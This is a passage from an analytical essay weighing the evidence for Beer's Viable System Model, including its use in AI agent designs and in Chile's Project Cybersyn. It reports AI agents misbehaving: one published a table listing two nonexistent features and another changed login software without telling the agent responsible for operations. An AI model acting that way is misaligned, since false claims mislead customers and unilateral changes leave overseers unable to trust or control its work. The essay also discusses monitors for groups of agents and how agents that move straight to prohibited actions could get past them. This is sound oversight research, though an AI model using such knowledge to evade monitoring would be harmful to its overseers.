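The advice to the software company so far assumes that Beer's five functions keep an organisation going. Beer claimed that they are necessary and sufficient for viability, which should be easy to refute. System 4 would be unnecessary if one organisation had flourished for decades without it, and the five functions would be insufficient if an organisation with all of them had still collapsed. Beer accepted this kind of test. He wrote that since nobody can prove a model, the remaining criterion is falsifiability, the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim must rule something out.

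But Beer also held that no interpretation of the model is the correct one, which makes the model harder to refute. Suppose the software company had no planners and still did well for ten years. A defender of the model could reply that the payments lead serves as System 4 by reading the trade press. If the company had a planning department and failed, the defender could reply that the department was a System 4 in name only. Either reply may be true. But if people choose the mapping after they know how the company fared, no outcome can count against the model. When critics objected that any organisation that exists must already be viable, Beer answered that it may not last. The makers of buggy whips didn't, but Beer's answer sets no date, so an organisation's survival so far can't disprove it.

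The two positions are compatible if analysts settle their interpretation before they know the outcomes. For example, two analysts could separately chart 40 companies from the same documents, without knowing how the companies were doing, and predict which would be in serious trouble within three years. This would show whether the analysts draw the same charts and whether predictions based on them are accurate. The test would also need a comparison, such as an experienced banker's forecast for the same companies, because anybody who studies an organisation closely for a week will find problems.

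Beer suggested a team of organisational pathologists who would rush to dying organisations, try to revive them, and carry out a post-mortem if that failed. He had done a little of this, but only when he happened to be there. Such a team would know the outcome in advance, so it would also have to examine healthy organisations in the same way.

### What surveys of managers found

The most detailed published test is a survey from a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria. Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, collected 349 completed questionnaires, mostly from senior managers, and could use 261. Respondents answered questions about the five functions, such as whether units are accountable for their own profits (System 1) and whether the company systematically examines its future environment (System 4). The survey used organisational culture as a stand-in for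 viability. Respondents placed their company on scales between opposites such as open and closed, adaptive and unadaptive, or modest and arrogant.

The table gives the standardised coefficients, which estimate how strongly each function is associated with a "viable" culture when the other four functions and the company's age and size stay the same.

| Function | All 261 companies | The 80 with fewer than 50 people |
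|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| System 2 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| System 3 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| System 4 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| System 5 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

A coefficient of 0.24 means that a company one standard deviation above average on System 5 and average on everything else scores about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on culture. The functions, together with company age and size, accounted for 48.5% of the differences in culture. Schwaninger and Scheef concluded that the results strongly corroborate the model.

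The result for System 3 did not fit the model. The researchers suggested that central management has taken new forms, such as teams and networks, which their questions missed. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and faulty questions could equally have produced the four favourable results. Companies with a strong System 3 also tended to have strong Systems 4 and 5, which makes the separate effects hard to estimate.

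The larger problem is that the same manager described both the company's structure and its culture. Suppose a share s of the variation in each set of answers reflects the manager's general opinion of the company, and the rest is unrelated. Then:

correlation between structure and culture = s

The overall score for the five functions correlated at 0.56 with culture. If respondents' general opinion of their company accounted for 56% of the variation in both sets of answers, that alone could produce this correlation. The true share is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much. Some questions also overlap, since one asks whether the company adapts its strategy and another whether its culture is adaptive. Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledge the problem of relying on a single informant for each company. They also tried three measures of financial performance over the previous three years, with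 inconclusive results.

Even with perfect answers, the survey would not test Beer's claim very directly. Its statistics add up the contributions of the functions, so a strong System 5 can make up for a weak System 2. But a necessary function has no substitute. If all five were necessary, a company with uneven scores should do worse than one with even scores and the same average, and the survey found no such effect. It counted a function as strong if it scored above 3 on a five-point scale. By that standard, 212 companies had no strong function at all, and they were presumably still in business. None had all five, so the survey couldn't test whether five are sufficient. (These counts are approximate, because they add up to 353 companies, more than the number of usable questionnaires.)

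The survey also provides no separate evidence about the audit channel, System 3\*. Its six questions on that channel covered sports outings and coffee with the staff as well as internal audits. The answers were statistically indistinguishable from those on System 3, so the analysis merged the two.

Schwaninger and Scheef describe two earlier dissertations that used smaller samples. Crisan Tran (2006) collected 104 questionnaires from start-ups and found that System 4 had a positive influence on viability, though the results as a whole were ambiguous. Frost (2005) studied knowledge-sharing groups of specialists at the engineering company Siemens and found a strong correlation between the model's functions and how long the groups lasted. How long a group lasts is much closer to what Beer meant by viability than a manager's opinion of the culture is.

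Michael Pfiffner's 2017 dissertation at Utrecht University studied slow crises that threaten an organisation's existence. It assessed 135 institutions by questionnaire and found that those that met the model's conditions less well were much more likely to be in crisis. SysCoI's *System viability of organizations and the aetiology of organizational crisis* (2018) quotes the consultant Patrick Hoverstadt, who gives the correlation as −0.78 and reads it as a prediction with almost 80% accuracy. But a correlation isn't a rate of correct predictions, and one of −0.78 means that the two measures share about 61% of their variation. A crisis can also damage the model's functions, for instance when a company short of cash closes its planning department and its directors take over daily operations. To show that weak functions cause crises, researchers would have to measure the functions first and then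 see which organisations fall into crisis.

### What case studies can show

Most of the evidence comes from consultants and researchers who applied the model themselves. Schwaninger concluded in *Design for viable organizations* (2006) that a number of cases corroborate Beer's claim, and repeated this conclusion in *Governance for intelligent organizations* (2018), adding the large survey as evidence. *Five experiences with the viable system model* draws on more than 100 consulting and training projects over seven years, mostly in German-speaking countries, and calls for more research on applications.

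In Brazil, researchers used the model to diagnose problems in two organisations that manage river basins in the Tocantins-Araguaia region. They found fragmented operations, weak coordination, little monitoring and a passive policy function. Investment in water policy then rose from 40,000 to 1 million reais, and the region gained a new agency to fill the gaps, according to an abstract published for the centenary conference of Metaphorum (2026), a community devoted to Beer's work. The changes took four to five years.

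In the river basin work, officials could understand the diagnosis and act on it, which matters because the model has a reputation for being obscure. It's unclear how much of the change was due to the model, because nobody tracked similar basins where it wasn't used. Another method might have found the same gaps, and the money might have arrived for other reasons. The largest application, in Chile, was also a single case with no comparison.

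Cases are also published selectively. Schwaninger and Scheef wrote that, to their knowledge, the literature reported no unsuccessful application of the model. This is worrying, because every management method fails somewhere. If consultants carried out 100 projects and published 20 successes, the true success rate could be anything from 20% to 100%.

### Agents whose builders used the model

Several developers have applied the model to their own AI agents. Kellogg, in *Viable Systems*, describes Strix, a personal agent that wakes every two hours and runs experiments on other language models at night, and Lumen, a coding agent that Kellogg uses at work. Enderle, in *Your AI Agents Need an Org Chart*, describes three agents that help run a small healthcare software business. Belshaw (2026), in *OrgLens*, used the model to describe Raven, an open-source program that passes tasks to specialised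 agents. Their mappings differ:

| | Strix and Lumen | Enderle's redesign | Raven, as Belshaw reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Use of software tools | Agents for development, operations and marketing | Specialist agents |
| System 2 | Version control, a lock and a queue | Rules on when agents must inform or consult each other | A graph that puts tasks in order |
| System 3 | A spending cap and lists of priorities | Weekly reports and fixed shares of resources | A module that checks each action before it runs |
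| System 3\* | None named | Checks of code, website and data every two weeks | An agent that watches long-running work |
| System 4 | Tools that bring in outside information | A watch on competitors, technology and law | Research agents and scheduled monitoring |
| System 5 | A written persona and values | Purpose, values and decisions reserved for a person | A persona and a "Curator" that set limits |

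These designs apply Beer's labels loosely. System 3 divides up resources in the first two but blocks actions in the third. Raven's supposed audit agent watches work as it runs, which is monitoring by Beer's description. Kellogg treats Lumen's queue mainly as System 2 but says it can also be seen as System 3. Belshaw thinks Raven resembles the model because anyone who builds a system from autonomous parts meets the problems Beer addressed. Belshaw may be right, but labels this loose would fit almost any agent program with tasks, a budget and written instructions.

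Kellogg built Strix before learning about the model. Kellogg considers agents like Strix as great an advance on ChatGPT as ChatGPT was on what came before, because they can work on hard problems for days. This is one user's experience, without measurements or a comparison agent. Kellogg's most specific observation is that Lumen was already busy but became useful and autonomous only after being given written values. Kellogg was also giving the agents feedback and letting them edit their own instructions, either of which might explain the improvement. A fairly easy way to test whether the values helped would be to give two copies of Lumen the same projects but only one of them the values.

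Kellogg reports having difficulty with algedonic signals in Strix and hadn't tried them in Lumen. Kellogg calls the main attempt "synthetic dopamine". Strix records its successes, such as a good experiment or a popular post on social media, in a file, and the last seven days of entries go into its memory. A second agent also checks each message that Strix sends for bad habits, such as idle questions that prolong a conversation, and prompts Strix to reflect.

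Neither is much like Beer's alarm. The file contains only good news, and Strix decides what counts. The bad news goes back to Strix, so it bypasses no intermediate layers and warns no person at the top. Kellogg also extends the term "algedonic" to any performance display that an agent can read, but a display read in the normal course of work is an ordinary report. The difficulty may therefore come partly from applying an alarm designed for a layered organisation to a single agent.

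Strix's *VSM* proposes that a language model must meet two conditions before it can be part of a viable system: it must be able to choose what to save for its own later use, and it must keep producing varied output over long periods. A researcher could measure both, but the page reports no results. It rejects sensitivity to algedonic signals as a condition, on the grounds that even tiny models react to feedback.

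Another agent, the Viable System Generator, uses Beer's model as its operating design and has a podcast, Viable Signals. The notes to the episode *Why the safest AI agents might be the ones that govern themselves* promote the model but provide no evidence that it helps. They argue that Ashby's law limits control from outside, and that people should therefore supervise how agents govern themselves instead of replacing that self-government. They mention six projects that arrived at Beer's design independently, but give no data. As the three mappings suggest, Beer's functions are easy to find in a design when one is looking for them. Ashby's law does limit outside control, but it doesn't ensure that an agent's control of itself will serve anyone else.

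Enderle's agents had worked together for less than a week when the marketing agent published a table listing two features that did not exist. The coding agent also changed the login software without telling the operations agent, which sent Enderle an alarm at two in the morning. Enderle then scored the setup against Beer's model and found that it had only one of the six functions, counting the audit channel separately.

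The redesign makes the marketing agent check with the development agent before mentioning a feature. An audit every two weeks covers the last five code changes, any differences between the website and the real product, and any patient data in the agents' logs. Enderle was also building ViableOS, a tool to generate such arrangements for other businesses.

Enderle's diagnosis is plausible and specific, and the audit checks the agents' work instead of their accounts of it. But Enderle reports no results from after the redesign. Even if the false claims stopped, it would be hard to credit Beer's model, because the redesign also requires a person to approve anything the marketing agent publishes. That rule alone might have prevented the problem, and an organisation could adopt it without using Beer's model.

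### Can an AI agent draw the chart?

Belshaw tried the reverse, using AI to apply the model to organisations. The agent's job was to read interview notes and describe the organisation in the model's terms, with a quotation to support each part. Ordinary code then checked this description for structural faults, such as missing coordination or a board that spends all its time on operations. A reader can dispute an entry in the description more easily than a confident paragraph, and the code always gives the same findings for the same description.

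Claude invented two organisations for the test, an energy co-operative with eleven planted problems and a food bank charity with seven. The code found all eighteen and raised no false alarms on the healthy parts Claude had included as a control. It also flagged two questions, for a person to judge, about whether an organisation had drifted from its purpose. A second test exposed three flaws in the code, one of which was that it reported the same problem twice.

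The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Claude wrote the organisations and the answers and set up the checking system, so the faults were of the kinds the code was meant to find. The code also worked from finished descriptions, and writing those is the harder part. According to the AI-written summary on Belshaw's page, the agent was better at writing them than Belshaw had expected, but it sometimes chose the wrong level of recursion or swapped components, as people do.

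Such an error can invalidate the rest of the analysis. One of the food bank's hubs runs parcels, a café and an advice desk in a single building. If the agent charts the café as a unit of the whole charity, the code will check for coordination between the café and the other hubs, when the café needs to coordinate with the advice desk downstairs. The resulting finding will be internally consistent but wrong. The trial also had no comparison, such as the same agent listing the organisation's problems without any model.

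### When every agent complies and the result is unfair

The clearest measured result in this group comes from a banking paper that uses Beer only slightly. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes ARIA, a way to govern groups of AI agents in finance. It cites Beer as the motivation for one of ARIA's six parts, the monitoring of the whole group of agents. The paper adds that its measurements do not come from organisational theory, and the design isn't divided into Beer's five systems.

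Their main example concerns loans. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has "thin files", meaning short credit histories, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending program lowers its score to allow for the uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

λ is how cautious the program is. Suppose λ is 0.3 and two applicants both have an estimate of 0.5. With the paper's uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65, their scores are 0.41 and about 0.31. If the program approves loans for scores above 0.35, only the first applicant gets one. The local rule requires equal treatment for applicants with the same score, and the program always follows it.

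In the simulation, 200 such programs became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no program violated the local rule. The gap stayed at about 5.2 points when a monitor overseeing all 200 programs responded to any gap above 5 points by reducing the authority of some programs and correcting the rest.

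A second simulation tested a measure of how far the agents' mix of actions has moved from the expected mix:

M₂ = 1 − D(observed ‖ expected) / ln 2

D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two distributions. M₂ is 1 when the two mixes are the same and 0 when they have nothing in common. Monitoring M₂ gave warning a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions. But the simulated agents always changed their mix of permitted actions before moving to the prohibited one. If they had gone straight to the prohibited action, most of the advantage would probably have disappeared.

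de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues state these limits plainly. The agents are formulas, not language models, and the monitor can see the gap perfectly and without delay. The loan example does confirm that checks on each unit can miss a fault of the whole, as happened with the £40 coat that sold for 40 pence. That supports having somebody look at the level above, which Beer recommended, but so do many other theories. The simulation compares monitoring the whole with not monitoring it, and doesn't compare Beer's model with another way of organising the monitoring.

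### Research that borrows the vocabulary

The gap between the model and the measurements is wider in *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (Fletcher, Khan and Fletcher, 2025). British universities spend heavily on deciding which papers to submit to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that grades each paper from one to four stars. The study draws on Beer's model to treat AI as a substitute for a function that academics now perform. In the experiment, ChatGPT scored 822 business and management papers from 11 institutions five times each, on a scale of 0 to 100%.

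The assessors had destroyed the grades of individual papers, so Fletcher and colleagues inferred the grade boundaries from each institution's published percentages, getting about 49%, 59% and 69%. But if three papers in ten received four stars, some boundary will always put three in ten above it, even if the scores are random. Matching the published percentages therefore can't show that the AI gave high scores to the right papers. For 52 papers, the AI's five scores varied by more than ten points, about the width of a grade. In early trials through the public chat page, the AI sometimes failed to receive a paper, invented one and gave it a plausible score. These findings are useful for judging AI as a marker, but they don't depend on Beer's model.

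*Pathways to AGI* comes from two of the same researchers, so it isn't independent support. It combines a critical history of the main AI companies with speculation and recommendations. It applies the model to the question of how capable AI systems might fit together, but doesn't test a system designed that way.

Angela Espinosa, one of the best-known researchers on the model, has applied it mainly to businesses, communities, regions and nations. A reading list from the ANU School of Cybernetics includes Espinosa's 2023 book on self-governance in business and society and a 2025 article on the model as a means of emancipation. Espinosa also edited the volume for Beer's centenary with Markus Schwaninger and José Pérez-Ríos. The summary in INDEP's *New Book Celebrates Centenary Of Stafford Beer’s Birth, Cybernetic Theories And Legacy* (2026) describes the model as the strongest organisation theory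 the editors know of. The volume is a tribute by friends and followers, so it is unlikely to be an impartial test of the model.

In the abstracts that Metaphorum published, only the economist David Teece makes an explicit claim about AI in use. He reports a working implementation that uses AI to measure requisite variety instead of merely asserting it. That would answer a serious objection to Beer's axioms, but the abstract gives no figures. Teece also argues that a firm can be viable in Beer's sense and still consistently lose to its competitors. Another speaker, Leonardo Lavanderos, warns that an organisation may keep the formal structure of viability while losing the relationships it needs to adapt. If either is right, a chart showing all five of Beer's functions gives little assurance that an organisation can compete or adapt.

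### A fairer test with AI agents

AI agents have a major advantage over companies as test subjects, because a researcher can copy them and run them again. Neel Kant's *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* suggests a suitable setting, a factory-building game. It argues that common benchmarks give an agent a fixed problem and so never test the balance between System 3, which runs things efficiently now, and System 4, which prepares for change. In the game, a researcher could change the goal halfway through or break part of the factory, then measure how well the agents recover. The paper is a proposal and reports no such experiment. It aims mainly to evaluate agents rather than Beer's model, but the same setting could be used for both.

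The software company could start by testing System 2. It could give its four teams of agents the same tasks on two copies of the shop's code. On one copy, the teams would have shared data rules and send each other notices. On the other, the company would spend the same money on an extra AI reviewer inside each team. If 20% of tasks led to a clash between teams on the copy with extra reviewers, and 10% did on the copy with coordination rules, about 200 tasks on each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice the company would need several copies for each setup, because one bad change can cause trouble in many later tasks.

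Systems 4 and 5 would be harder to test. A System 4 helps only when the environment changes, so the researcher has to surprise the agents, preferably with changes the test's designers did not have in mind when they built it. System 5 may matter only in the rare cases where efficiency conflicts with purpose. A short trial that found no benefit from either would therefore be weak evidence against the model.

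## What did critics object to, and what did Chile show?

From 1971 to 1973 the Chilean government tried to regulate its nationalised industries with Project Cybersyn, a system based on the Viable System Model. The project shows how parts of the model fared in a country where people disagreed about who should own and run the factories. Several critics thought the model had little to offer in such a situation.

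Beer told the story of the Chilean project in the second edition of *Brain of the Firm*, warning that he could tell it only in the first person. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, by the historian Medina (2006), draws on archives and interviews with people who worked on the project. The two accounts agree on most events but differ on how much of the system ever ran.

### What the project was for

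Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970 with about 37% of the vote. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Fewer than a quarter of the firms it expropriated in the first year had been on its list of planned takeovers, and workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes. The government appointed people called interventors to run the firms and divided these posts equally among the coalition's parties, whether or not each party had competent candidates. According to Beer, many of the departing foreign managers took their companies' records with them, sometimes even the order books.

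Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development agency, wrote to Beer in July 1971. Beer arrived in November, and in just over a week he and Flores's team agreed on a plan to get a first version working by March 1972.

Beer wanted to give the workers' committees in the factories access to computing power. Allende asked for a decentralising, anti-bureaucratic system that was open to workers' participation. But Medina also quotes Allende as saying his government would always favour a centralised economy, with companies conforming to its planning. So from the start, the system had to serve both the factories' independence and the government's control over them.

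### The four parts of the system

Chile had few computers and little foreign currency to buy more, so the team got time on only one mainframe, in Santiago. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the previous government had bought 400 telex machines, which send typed messages over a network, and never installed them. The team used these to link the factories with the computer. Each company sent its figures once a day. Beer exaggerated when he called this regulation in real time, but it was much faster than Chile's ordinary economic statistics, which took six months to collect.

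The second part was the statistical filter, a program called Cyberstride. Researchers drew a flow chart of each factory to find the few quantities that mattered most, such as stocks of raw material or the output of a bottleneck. They also recorded absenteeism as a rough measure of social unease. The program used a method that two statisticians had published only in December 1971. The method assigns probabilities to several explanations for an unusual figure, such as a passing error, a sudden lasting change or a new trend, and revises them as more figures arrive.

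For example, suppose a cement works' index suddenly falls. Experience suggests a 90% chance that this is a passing error and a 10% chance that it is a lasting drop. The next day's figure is just as low, which would happen 2% of the time after a passing error and 60% of the time after a lasting drop. Then:

P(lasting drop) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.77

The plant could get a warning after two days, when a monthly average would barely have changed. But each data series had to be tuned separately. In May 1972 the team took a week to handle eight series, and by July the program was routinely processing thirty.

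The third part was an economic simulator for trying out policies over several years, which would have served System 4. Its team put little trust in the results because the national statistics it used were out of date. Beer planned to use the daily figures instead, but this never happened.

The last part was the operations room, a hexagon ten metres across with seven chairs and a set of wall screens. Its projectors held 1,200 slides. Occupants chose among them with five large buttons, which gave 32 combinations, enough for a list of thirty titles. Staff had to change some of the other displays by hand. Beer wanted workers' committees to be able to use such rooms, and the buttons let people operate them without typing. Medina points out that Beer also praised the buttons for removing "the girl between themselves and the machinery", meaning the typist. The designers assumed that the decision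 makers would be men, and they didn't count clerical staff among the workers.

### How much of it ran?

| | Beer's account | Medina's account |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the system | About 400, or some 70% of the socio-industrial economy, by late 1972 | More than 100, or 26.7% of the nationalised industries, by May 1973 |
| Figures from each factory | Ten or a dozen | About five |
| Operations room | In experimental working order on 10 January 1973 | Never operational |
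| Warnings | The factory hears first, and the next level only if the problem lasts | In practice, results went straight to CORFO |

The two coverage figures can't describe the same thing. If a little over 100 companies made up 26.7% of the nationalised industries, there were about 400 in all, so Beer's figure would include nearly the whole sector. He may have counted every company that could send a telex, while the official figure that Medina cites counted only those whose data the project had begun to use. The companies in the official count produced half the sector's revenue, so the team had included many of the large ones. Medina concludes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that Chile never completely implemented the system.

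The difference over warnings matters more, because Beer's case for the factories' freedom depended on their receiving warnings first. But Isaquino Benadof, who ran the data processing, told Medina that his office received the figures every afternoon, ran the program and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. The same telex lines and program could have been used to warn the factories first, so they lost their head start only because of where the staff sent the results.

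Workers took much less part in the system than Beer intended. The research teams were supposed to build each factory's model with the people who worked there. Beer admitted that this did not always happen in the intended spirit, and that professionals tended to condescend to workers. Medina found that engineers often dealt only with managers, and that most workers never knew the system existed. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that people accepted the work as long as it made traditional management more effective. The results were more encouraging at the appliance maker MADEMSA, where employees used the figures to work out bonuses and promote collective production, but the company dropped the project when its interventor left.

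### The strike and the coup

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck drivers went on strike against the government, and shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre that used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where fuel and food were running short. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. A CORFO official, Gustavo Silva, credited it with coordinating the 200 trucks whose drivers remained loyal to the government.

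The government survived, and Allende made Flores minister of the economy. Medina considers the network vital to the government's survival. The number of messages shows that officials relied on it, but the evidence that the government would have fallen without it comes mainly from people who had worked on the project or for the government. The strike is also weak evidence for the Viable System Model, because the statistical filter played little part. People sent each other typed messages and a central office directed the trucks, which any government with 400 spare telex machines could have done without the model.

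The strike also exposed a fault in Beer's chart of the economy. The chart divided industry by ownership, and so treated distribution as a link between factories and their customers. The truck owners showed that distribution had its own management, which could halt the factories. Meanwhile, neighbourhood councils and volunteer groups had begun to organise supplies themselves. Beer concluded that he had mixed up two levels of recursion, and in December he proposed a new level at which industry, distribution and the community would each be a System 1 unit. This was a reasonable correction, but he made it after the crisis. He had not seen from the model beforehand that distribution belonged on the chart as a separate unit.

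By then Beer wanted to extend cybernetics from production to the rest of government, including the meters citizens could use to show their approval. Flores, however, had come to think that the system could do little about inflation, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of violence. Truck owners struck again in August 1973. The network again showed which trucks and roads were available, but it couldn't stop people from attacking the trucks.

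On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the palace. Members of the team left CORFO with project documents. The military tried to understand the system, failed, and dismantled the room. Because the coup ended the project before the system was finished, nobody can know how the finished version would have worked. The coup isn't evidence that the system had failed, since information about production could not have stopped it.

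### Was it a model of tyranny?

Several critics attacked the project while it was running. John Adams reviewed a public lecture by Beer in 1973 and called his design "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". Thomas, who collected the main criticisms, quotes Adams's argument that because the model's function is control, it works for a slave and a master just as it does for a worker and a minister. Adams added that Chile's crisis was about who should control the country, and that Beer was giving one of the contenders a powerful tool.

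Events gave this argument some support. Members of Chile's opposition parties wrote to congratulate Beer on the design, apart from its emphasis on workers' participation. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. People who rejected Allende's aims could evidently imagine using the tools for their own. Beer warned in April 1973 that the tools could become "instruments of oppression" if people took the system apart and used only some of them.

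One answer is that Adams misread Beer's idea of control. Pickering (2004), in *The science of the unknowable*, reads all of Beer's work as an attempt to build systems that adapt to surroundings they can never fully control. That reading is fair to Beer's intentions, and the law of requisite variety offers little support to a tyrant who wants to dictate everything. But a tyrant could also learn from Beer to leave the details to local officials and watch a few indices.

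Thomas replies that the model is free of values, that it describes what any viable system needs, much as physiology describes what a body needs, and that it can't be responsible for how people use it. This clears the model of being inherently tyrannical, but Thomas thereby concedes Adams's main point. If the model suits a democracy and a dictatorship equally well, whatever protects people from its misuse has to come from outside it.

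In 1977 the operational researcher Patrick Rivett asked who controls the controller. Beer's levels of recursion give each controller another one above it, up to a level that people agree to treat as final. Thomas prefers a test from Karl Popper, who asked how people can organise institutions so that bad rulers do little damage. Popper thought it was a mistake to ask who should rule, because anyone chosen may rule badly. He called a state politically free if its citizens can replace the government without bloodshed when a majority wants to.

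By this test, Allende's government was not a tyranny. Allende had sat in the senate for 25 years, lost three presidential elections and won the fourth. But the test applies to a nation and its government, so it doesn't establish whether the workers in a textile factory could get rid of a bad interventor or challenge the figures CORFO used to judge them.

### Freedom within limits that others set

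In a 1980 review of *The Heart of Enterprise*, the systems scientist Peter Checkland objected to its account of autonomy. Beer gives units only as much freedom as is compatible with the cohesion of the whole, and Checkland found that prospect frightening because the book treats the whole as a single thing with a single purpose. In the software company example, the rule on prices reduced the four teams' freedom by three bits. That calculation rests on the assumption that there should be one shop. If the search team wanted to leave and start its own business, the need for cohesion would already be a reason against it.

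Every organisation limits its members for the sake of the whole, and Beer's rule at least requires the centre to justify each limit. Checkland's objection is strongest where members can't leave and have no say in what the whole is for. A programmer who dislikes the shop's purpose can look for another job. Leaving was much harder for a Chilean worker, and some citizens can't emigrate at all.

The philosopher Werner Ulrich made the most thorough criticism in 1981. He distinguished a system's ability to keep itself stable, which he called intrinsic control, from its members' ability to choose their own goals and answer for them, which he called intrinsic motivation. He argued that Beer's model provides intrinsic control but takes the goals from outside the system. In Chile, it helped workers produce more without helping them decide what to produce or why. Ulrich accepted that the government's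 overall purpose was democratic socialism, but thought the tool was closer to "managerial fascism".

Thomas answers that production affected freedom too. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million Chilean families had no home and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. People without food have very few choices, so a factory that makes more food gives them more freedom. This is a strong reply to the idea that efficiency was a trivial or sinister goal. But Thomas also holds that freedom depends on who sets the limits on a person's choices, and Ulrich's objection on that point stands. The need for more food doesn't explain why the people making it should have no say in how the factory ran.

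Beer published a reply to Ulrich in 1983, but his account in *Brain of the Firm* already contains some of the best evidence against the criticism. The workers' committees were to agree on the value of each factory's capability and the time it had to recover from a problem. A factory could also add any index it liked, without telling anyone what the index measured, and the computer would monitor it for that factory alone. For example, workers who cared more about accidents than output could have used the system to track accidents.

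The design let people at lower levels set some of the system's purposes, so "fascism" describes it poorly, and Ulrich was probably wrong about what the tools allowed. In practice people had little chance to do this, because they can't add an index to a system they have never heard of, so Ulrich was largely right about how the tools were used.

### When people disagree about the purpose

The British systems scientist Michael Jackson drew on such criticisms to argue where the model is useful. In the 1980s he and Paul Keys sorted problem situations by how complex the system is and how far the people in it agree. Jackson later distinguished people who share a purpose, people with different purposes who can still compromise, and people who are coerced. He placed the Viable System Model among the methods for complex systems whose members share a purpose.

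On this view, the model can help a steelworks where everyone wants to make good rods but the divisions hoard material. If half the staff want to turn the works into a co-operative and the owners refuse, the model assigns the question to System 5 but includes no method for settling it fairly. Even sympathetic studies have left this gap. In a doctoral thesis, Beckford (1993) argued that the model serves managers better than older theories of organisation, but treated its contribution to dealing with conflict as a separate debate.

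Chile fits Jackson's view well. Beer's team treated labour largely as one input among others, but as Medina observes, workers could criticise and resist the state. The truck owners didn't want the economy to run smoothly under Allende, so better coordination could not win them over.

Cybersyn could expose Chile's divisions without creating them, so critics should not blame it for them. The truck owners' quarrel with the government began with nationalisation and would have reached a crisis without the telex network. A chart that shows a unit has no say in its targets may even help that unit to complain, but this depends on who can see the chart. During the strike only the government had the daily picture of roads, trucks and stocks, and it used this picture to defeat the strikers.

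### Who benefits, who decides and who is left out?

Ulrich developed his own method for such cases, called critical systems heuristics. It assumes that anyone who describes a system must draw a boundary around what counts as relevant, and that this choice favours some people over others. Ulrich and Reynolds set out twelve questions that make these choices explicit. BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* explains that users ask both what is and what ought to be.

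The table applies the questions to a plan the software company's policy group might consider, which would let agents charge shoppers different prices based on their past purchases.

| | The three questions | Answers for individual prices |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? What is the purpose? How do we measure success? | The company and some shoppers. Higher profit. Revenue per visit |
| Power | Who decides? What do they control? What is beyond their control? | The policy group. The pricing agents and shoppers' data. The law and rivals' prices |
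| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? What do they know? What is supposed to guarantee success? | The planning agents. What each shopper will probably pay. A trial on 1% of shoppers |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? How can those people challenge the plan? Whose view of the world does it rest on? | Nobody. They can shop elsewhere. The company's view that a price is fair if somebody pays it |

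Asking what should be the case changes several answers. Shoppers who pay more might think that success should include a limit on price differences and that somebody should speak for them before the trial begins. These answers are not more accurate than the company's. Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, describes the choice between boundaries as a matter of legitimacy rather than validity.

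Answering the questions shows whether anyone speaks for the shoppers, which Beer's charts do not. On a chart of the software company, shoppers are part of the environment. The company must have enough variety to deal with them, but none of the five systems has to include them. Still, the method cannot make anyone act on the answers. The policy group could fill in the table honestly, see that nobody speaks for the shoppers, and approve the plan anyway.

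### People under AI supervision

Jackson's condition is easier to meet for software agents than for people, as long as the agents do not work against their overseers. The payments agents, for example, do not stop work in a dispute over its purpose. But AI oversight also affects the people who work alongside the agents and those who live with their decisions, and the critics' objections apply fully to them.

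In Chile an elected government set the system's purpose, though many citizens opposed it. A company's policy group can set the purpose of a hundred AI agents without asking anyone, and the agents will pursue it more consistently than employees would. Employees who think a target is foolish often soften it, for instance by giving a customer a refund that the rules don't allow. Agents do this much less, so whoever sets their purpose needs to hear objections beforehand.

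AI also lets a supervisor watch far more. Cybersyn collected at most a dozen numbers a day from a whole factory. Suppose the shop has 50 people who answer complaints, and each handles 60 conversations a day. A manager who reads 30 of these 3,000 conversations sees 1% of them. An AI supervisor can read them all. If it wrongly finds fault with 2%, it makes 60 false findings a day, more than one for every employee. The company could do this with the same program that checks its AI agents, and hardly anybody would notice when it began to check people.

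Beer's design suggests two protections: discarding figures that show nothing unusual, and letting the people concerned see a warning first and have time to respond. Both proved fragile in Chile. The team stored data it had meant to throw away, so that it could make comparisons with another plan, and Benadof's office sent the results straight to CORFO. A company that wants these protections to last should build them into the software, which could, for example, delete routine records after a week and withhold a finding from the manager until the employee has had two days to answer it.

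Affected people also need recourse, meaning a way to get a decision changed. Suppose the agents refuse 1,000 refunds a month, 50 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wronged shoppers complains, the company receives five justified complaints and may estimate its error rate at 0.5% instead of the actual 5%. A person who rechecks 100 random refusals would find about five errors, whether or not anyone had complained. The company could then look for similar cases and refund those shoppers too.

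Popper's question about bad rulers is a good guide to handling complaints. The person who hears an appeal should be able to reverse the decision and should not answer to the manager whose agents made it. An employee who disputes an AI supervisor's finding needs the same kind of appeal, and also a colleague or union representative who can see how often the supervisor is wrong and have it switched off during an investigation. The company should put these rights in writing, because at MADEMSA the workers' use of the system lasted only as long as one sympathetic manager was there.

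## What fails when an overseen part works against its overseer?

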